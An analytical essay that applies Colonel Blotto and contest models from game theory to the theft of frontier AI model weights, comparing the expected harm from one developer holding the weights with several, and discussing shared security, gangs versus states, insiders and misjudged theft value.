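In a Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide limited forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and each commander wants to win as much as possible in total. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the game to the mathematician Émile Borel, who solved a case with equal armies and three battlefields in 1921. The name comes from a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force. The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal armies and three or more equally valuable battlefields only in 2006.

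The game is hard to solve because any fixed plan is dangerous. If a defender with 100 troops always puts 25 in each of four forts, an attacker with 26 can take any one of them. Both commanders therefore do best by varying their plans at random.

Researchers often use a simpler version, General Lotto, in which each side must stay within its budget only on average. If the defender's budget *X* is larger than the attacker's budget *Y*, the defender can expect to keep a share 1 − *Y*/(2*X*) of the total value. If *X* is smaller, the expected share is *X*/(2*Y*). Neither formula depends on the number of battlefields, because a defender who loses one still keeps the others.

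The number of targets matters when losing one means losing everything. For a defender with budget *X* who must hold all *n* targets against an attacker with budget *Y*, Paarporn and Marden give the chance of success as 1 − *nY*/(2*X*) if *X* is at least *nY*, and *X*/(2*nY*) otherwise. With equal budgets, the defender holds a single target 50% of the time but holds all of four only 12.5% of the time. It would need four times the attacker's budget to get back to 50%. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) expresses the attacker's strength as the ratio *nY*/*X*, so defending four targets is as hard as defending one against an attacker with four times the budget.

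These results fit AI developers only loosely. Both sides in a Blotto game have fixed budgets and gain nothing by saving, so the attacker spends everything however little the prize is worth. A state can decide how much to spend based on what it would gain. Five AI companies also have five separate security budgets, and no single defender can quickly move money between them.

### An attacker who needs only one success

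In Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007), both sides choose how much to spend. The defender must hold every front because the attacker needs to win only one. If the attacker spends *a* on a front and the defender spends *d*, the attacker wins it with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*), so the side that spends less still has a chance.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the formulas for what each side should spend and prove that there is only one solution. Applied to a defender who values holding everything at 200 and an attacker who values one success at 40, they give these results:

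| Fronts | Defender's total spending | Attacker's total spending | Chance that the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 6 | 17% |
| 2 | 46 | 9 | 31% |
| 4 | 64 | 13 | 52% |
| 6 | 67 | 13 | 67% |

With four fronts, the defender spends more than twice as much as with one and loses three times as often. With six, its spending uses up the whole expected benefit. With more than six, the defender sometimes gives up and spends nothing. An AI developer might similarly decide, without announcing it, that a higher security level isn't worth paying for.

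In theory, the attacker in this game should try every target, because the first unit of effort on each one achieves the most. Kovenock and colleagues tested this on 96 students, who played with four targets and these same prizes. Attackers won 51% of the time, almost exactly as the theory predicts, but they attacked at most one target in 54% of rounds and all four in only 24%. Among players who did not spend wildly, those who attacked a single target also earned less on average. Students playing for a few dollars are a poor guide to how an intelligence agency would behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that every thief will try every developer.

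### Defenders who move first

An AI developer builds its defences before the thief decides where to strike. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, Powell (2009) shows that this order makes the problem much simpler, and the defender no longer needs to randomise. It should divide its resources to make the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible. Suppose a leading developer's model is worth four times as much to a thief as a follower's. A 10% chance of stealing the leader's model is then as attractive as a 40% chance of stealing the follower's, so a government that guarded both equally would waste effort on the follower.

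*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence and intelligence. A shared enclave design or a warning about a spy would do this for AI developers, and such measures avoid the usual penalty for having more targets. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) deals with a defender who knows better than the attacker where the weak points are. Spending more on a weak site protects it but may also reveal to the attacker that it is weak.

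*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) summarises a model that Bier built with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. The attacker sees the defences and picks one target, but the defender doesn't know which target the attacker values most. Strengthening the protection of one target therefore makes an attack on the others more likely, and a target can even be too secure. For example, thieves deterred by very strong defences around a moderately valuable AI model may turn to a more valuable one elsewhere.

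Guarding only the best target can be pointless, because attackers may switch to the next best. In Bier's example, if a technology made every building of more than 100 storeys invulnerable, terrorists might attack one with 99. Similarly, perfect security for the leading AI model would achieve little if the second best were almost as good and easy to steal.

The model also shows that two defenders acting separately spend more in total than a single defender would, because each ignores the attacks it diverts to the other. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, firms instead spend too little, because a rival's breach hurts them however careful they are. Both effects would apply to AI developers, and which is stronger would depend on the thief. If a state has one top-priority operation to direct at a single company, each company gains by being a less attractive target than the others. If the state has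 enough operations to attack every company, none can divert it to another, and the companies are more likely to spend too little.

When there are very many identical targets, a single defender in Bier's model protects none of them, because each is so unlikely to be attacked. This might be a serious worry for the hundreds of sites that could one day hold frontier developers' weights, but it is not for a handful of developers. Bier suggests penalizing attackers in such cases, for example through retaliation or the loss of foreign aid. This works only if the victim can identify the attacker.

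In Bier's model, the defender also does better by announcing its defences than by hiding them, if it has divided them sensibly, because the announcement steers attackers away from the most valuable targets. Bier accepts that secrecy and deception can still help. For example, a thief who doesn't know which machine holds the valuable file may waste time on a decoy, so a developer could plant fake weight files.

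### How much one company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. In their model, the expected loss without extra security is the probability of a breach times the loss it would cause. Each extra dollar spent on security lowers that probability, but by less than the one before. The company should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

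For two broad families of curves that relate security spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend is provably never more than about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss. For one simple curve, the limit is 25%. But curves with other shapes can justify spending almost the whole expected loss.

In the earlier example, a theft with a 30% chance of happening would cost the developer $4 billion and everyone else $50 billion. Under Gordon and Loeb's rule, the developer should spend at most about $440 million on defence, or nearly $6 billion if it counted everyone's losses. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to what a profit-seeking developer will do, but a poor guide to what a government should want. Gordon and Loeb exclude from their model catastrophic losses, the protection of national assets, and defences that protect several sets of information with related risks, as a shared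 facility would. Their model also treats the threat as fixed, whereas a real thief can respond to what the developer spends.

### Models built for AI

Researchers have built several security games with AI in mind, but none of them covers how to divide defence among few or many targets. The closest to weight theft is in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), where an attacker controls the server that runs the model and tries to smuggle the weights out. That game involves only one server, so it doesn't compare one developer with several. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an AI lab decides how to release a model that both software makers and hackers will use, and nobody steals the weights.

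Two other papers model how attackers respond to defences. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender who installs more AI protection gives the attacker more reason to invest in AI that weakens that protection. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. Neither paper compares a single holder of model weights with several.

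### A simple contest over weights

The formula *a*/(*a* + *d*) from Clark and Konrad's model, where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is the defender's, is enough for a rough comparison if the attacker can see the defences and choose its effort. The formula suits computer security fairly well. If a thief and a defender are racing to find the same flaw, and each finds it at a rate proportional to its effort, the thief's chance of finding it first is exactly *a*/(*a* + *d*).

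Let *V* be what a successful theft is worth to the thief, in the same units as its effort *a*. A holder has defence *d* if a thief who spends *d* has an even chance of success. So *d* measures protection and not money, and a well-run company may get more of it per dollar. The thief's best effort follows in four steps:

1. The thief expects to gain *Va*/(*a* + *d*) − *a*.
2. One more unit of effort adds *Vd*/(*a* + *d*)² to the expected winnings and costs one unit. The thief should stop when these are equal, which happens when (*a* + *d*)² = *Vd*.
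3. The best effort is therefore *a* = √(*Vd*) − *d*. If *V* is no greater than *d*, no effort is worthwhile and the thief stays away.
4. Putting this effort into *a*/(*a* + *d*) gives a chance of success of 1 − √(*d*/*V*).

For example, suppose a sole holder has a defence of 100 and its model is worth 400 to a thief. The thief spends 100 and succeeds half the time.

More defence always lowers the chance of theft in this contest, but the thief's effort rises until *d* reaches a quarter of *V*, then falls. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* describes another model in which attackers may try harder to make up for a better defence or may try less hard. More attacks after a developer improves its security therefore don't show that the improvement failed.

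The contest also changes how much a defender should spend. If a unit of defence costs as much as a unit of the thief's effort and a theft would cost the defender *L*, the best defence is *L*²/(4*V*), up to a maximum of *V*, at which the thief gives up. For a model worth 400 to the thief, a defender who would lose 400 from the theft should spend 100, which leaves an even chance of theft. One who would lose 800 should spend 400, which deters the thief completely. That is half the loss, well above 37%, because in the contest extra defence also discourages the attacker. The harm to the world from a stolen frontier model could easily be more than twice the thief's gain, so a government may want full deterrence where a company would accept an even chance of theft.

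### One holder or four

Suppose that four equal developers share the sole holder's defence of 100, so each has 25. If a theft is still worth 400, a thief who picks one of them succeeds 75% of the time. If the value falls to 100 because the four have a smaller lead over the thief's alternatives, the chance is 50%, the same as for the sole holder. The chance depends only on the ratio of *d* to *V*, so it stays the same only if the value of a theft falls in proportion to each holder's defence.

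But thieves can attack more than one holder. If each of the four models is worth 100 to some thief and thieves attack all four, the chance of at least one theft is 94%. The holders can lower this chance by sharing defences. If 47 of the original 100 units are things that all four can use at once, such as designs and warnings, and the holders divide the other 53 equally, each has a defence of 60 and the chance of at least one theft falls to 64%.

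Expected harm depends on how likely a theft is and how much damage it would do to the world. In the table, expected harm includes only the first theft, since stealing a second, equally good model adds little harm.

| Arrangement | *d* per holder | *V* | Chance of at least one theft | Expected harm if a theft costs the world *V* | Expected harm if it costs the world 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
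| Sole holder | 100 | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Four holders, one attacked | 25 | 400 | 75% | 300 | 300 |
| Four holders, one attacked | 25 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 200 |
| Four holders, all attacked | 25 | 100 | 94% | 94 | 375 |
| Four holders with shared security, all attacked | 60 | 100 | 64% | 64 | 256 |

Once thieves attack all four holders, a theft is more likely than with a sole holder, even if the four share security. Four holders are still better if the harm from a theft falls along with the value to the thief, but worse if the harm stays at 400. For four holders to be better, the harm has to fall by more than 22% with shared security and by more than 47% without it.

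The 94% is too high for a single thief who wants only one model, because such a thief has little reason to make four full efforts. A thief who attacks all four at the same time and gains nothing from a second success should spend only about 8 on each, and gets at least one model 67% of the time. A thief who tries them in turn and stops after the first success gets a model 87% of the time. The 94% better fits four separate thieves, such as four states that don't share what they steal.

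In these examples, every holder is also equally careful. If three holders have a defence of 60 and the fourth has only 10, the chance of at least one theft rises from 64% to 85%, and the fourth holder has a 68% chance of losing its model.

If the four holders are unequal in capability, a government free to place defence anywhere might protect only the leader. Suppose the leader's model is worth 400 and each of three followers' models is worth 100. The thief's expected profit from attacking a holder is (√*V* − √*d*)². If the government gives all 100 units of defence to the leader, the thief expects a profit of 100 from attacking either the leader or an undefended follower. Moving any units to the followers would raise the expected profit from attacking the leader. With 200 units to place, Powell's rule gives about 171 to the leader and about 10 to each follower. These figures suggest that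 an agency with few good security teams should send most of them to the leading company, as long as the followers really are far behind.

### The input that decides the comparison

Changing one input at a time shows how robust the result is. In the baseline, four holders have a defence of 60 and a value and harm of 100 per theft, while a sole holder has a defence of 100 and a value and harm of 400. Thieves attack every holder.

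| Change | Expected harm, four holders | Expected harm, sole holder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 200 |
| Each of the four has a defence of 25 | 94 | 200 |
| Ten holders instead of four | 92 | 200 |
| AI halves the cost of attacking | 91 | 259 |
| The sole holder has a defence of 300 | 64 | 54 |
| A theft from any of the four costs the world 400, though it is still worth 100 to the thief | 256 | 200 |
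| A theft from any of the four is worth 300 and does harm of 300 | 288 | 200 |

Adding holders or weakening their defences makes dispersal worse but doesn't reverse the result, because expected harm can't exceed the harm from one theft. The sole holder would have to almost triple its defence to be the safer arrangement. The answer usually depends on how much less one theft is worth, and how much less harm it does, when several developers have equally good models. With these figures, the sole holder becomes safer once the value of a theft from one of the four and the harm it does both exceed about 217.

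A state gains as much from stealing the weights of any one of four equal developers as from stealing those of a sole leader with the same lead, so having four developers doesn't automatically lower the value of a theft.

Complete deterrence requires the same total defence for one holder or several if the value of each target falls in proportion to the number of holders. A sole holder would need a defence of 400, and each of four would need 100. If each target were still worth 400, the four would need 1,600 in total, less whatever they could share.

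### A state and a criminal gang

A stolen model may be worth little to a gang, and its value may hardly depend on the number of developers, because the gang could use whatever model it can download instead. The next table gives the chance that one thief succeeds against one holder.

| Thief | Sole holder, *d* = 100 | One of four, *d* = 25 | One of four, *d* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that values a theft at 400 from the sole holder and 100 from one of four | 50% | 50% | 23% |
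| State that values a theft at 400 either way | 50% | 75% | 61% |
| Gang that values a theft at 50 either way | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| The same gang after AI halves its costs | 0% | 50% | 23% |

The sole holder deters the gang entirely, and so do the four holders if shared security gives each of them a defence above 50. With a defence of 25 each, they attract an attack that nobody would have made on the sole holder. Against a gang, the answer therefore depends mainly on whether the least protected holder's defence is above what the theft is worth. Cheaper attacks have the same effect as a more valuable model, so AI tools that lower the cost of an attack could make a holder worth attacking even if its defences and the model's value hadn't changed.

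No real gang calculates so exactly, and a chance of exactly zero is unrealistic. A reckless gang that spends 5 units whatever the odds would succeed 5% of the time against the sole holder, 17% against a defence of 25 and 8% against a defence of 60, which is the same order as for a gang that calculates exactly. The harm could also be far more than 50 if the gang sold or published the model.

For a state, the scarcity of its best operations can matter as much as the chance of success. In the example with equal holders, attacking the sole holder brings an expected profit of 100, while attacking one of four holders, each with a defence of 25 and a value of 100, brings only 25. If the state could earn 50 by using the same specialists against a military target, it would attack the sole holder but none of the four. Bier calls this effect an opportunity cost. It does little to restrain standard operations,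 which are much less scarce.

So the same four developers could be safer from a state's top-priority operations than a sole holder would be, but more exposed to gangs. Shared security is most useful for reducing that exposure, since it can make every holder too secure for a gang to breach without making any of them a more valuable target.

### Insiders, stealth and timing

The contest model assumes that every theft takes effort. A disgruntled employee may copy the weights without effort, or out of principle. If each of four holders has a 2% yearly chance of such a theft, the chance of at least one is about 8% a year, regardless of the thief's *V* or the quality of the defence against outsiders. A sole developer with four times the staff could have a similar risk.

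In the contest, theft also happens only once and everyone knows the result. In practice, an intruder who goes unnoticed can return for the next model, so the break-in is worth more than the first model stolen. Suppose that undetected access to the sole holder lets a thief take four successive models worth 400 each. The prize rises to 1,600, and the thief's chance of success against a defence of 100 rises from 50% to 75%. Detecting intruders early therefore lowers the prize, *V*, as well as raising the defence, *d*.

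*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* includes some of this timing. Its attacker gains only while the flaw stays usable, so quick repair reduces the damage even after a break-in. That is too optimistic for weights, because repairing the flaw doesn't recover stolen weights.

Both *d* and *V* also change over time, perhaps at different speeds in a merged project than in four separate ones, so an analyst would have to repeat the comparison for each year.

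### Mistakes about the value of a theft

Nobody knows *V*, so the thief acts on its own estimate. A state that wrongly believes a model will bring military dominance will spend accordingly, and the chance of theft will be high even if the model turns out to be disappointing. A defender can do little about this except avoid exaggerating what its models can do.

A defender who underestimates the value of a theft risks losing weights, while one who overestimates it only wastes defence. Suppose a government believes a theft from any of four developers is worth 100 and gives each a defence of 100. If it is right, calculating thieves stay away. If the true value is 200, a thief who attacks one developer succeeds 29% of the time, and thieves who attack all four get at least one model 75% of the time. If the government instead assumes 200 when the true value is 100, it wastes 100 units of defence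 on each developer but loses no weights. A government that is unsure should therefore plan for a value above its best guess whenever the harm from a theft would far exceed the cost of the extra defence. It also has to revise the figure with every new model, because a defence that deterred theft of the previous model may be too weak for the new one.
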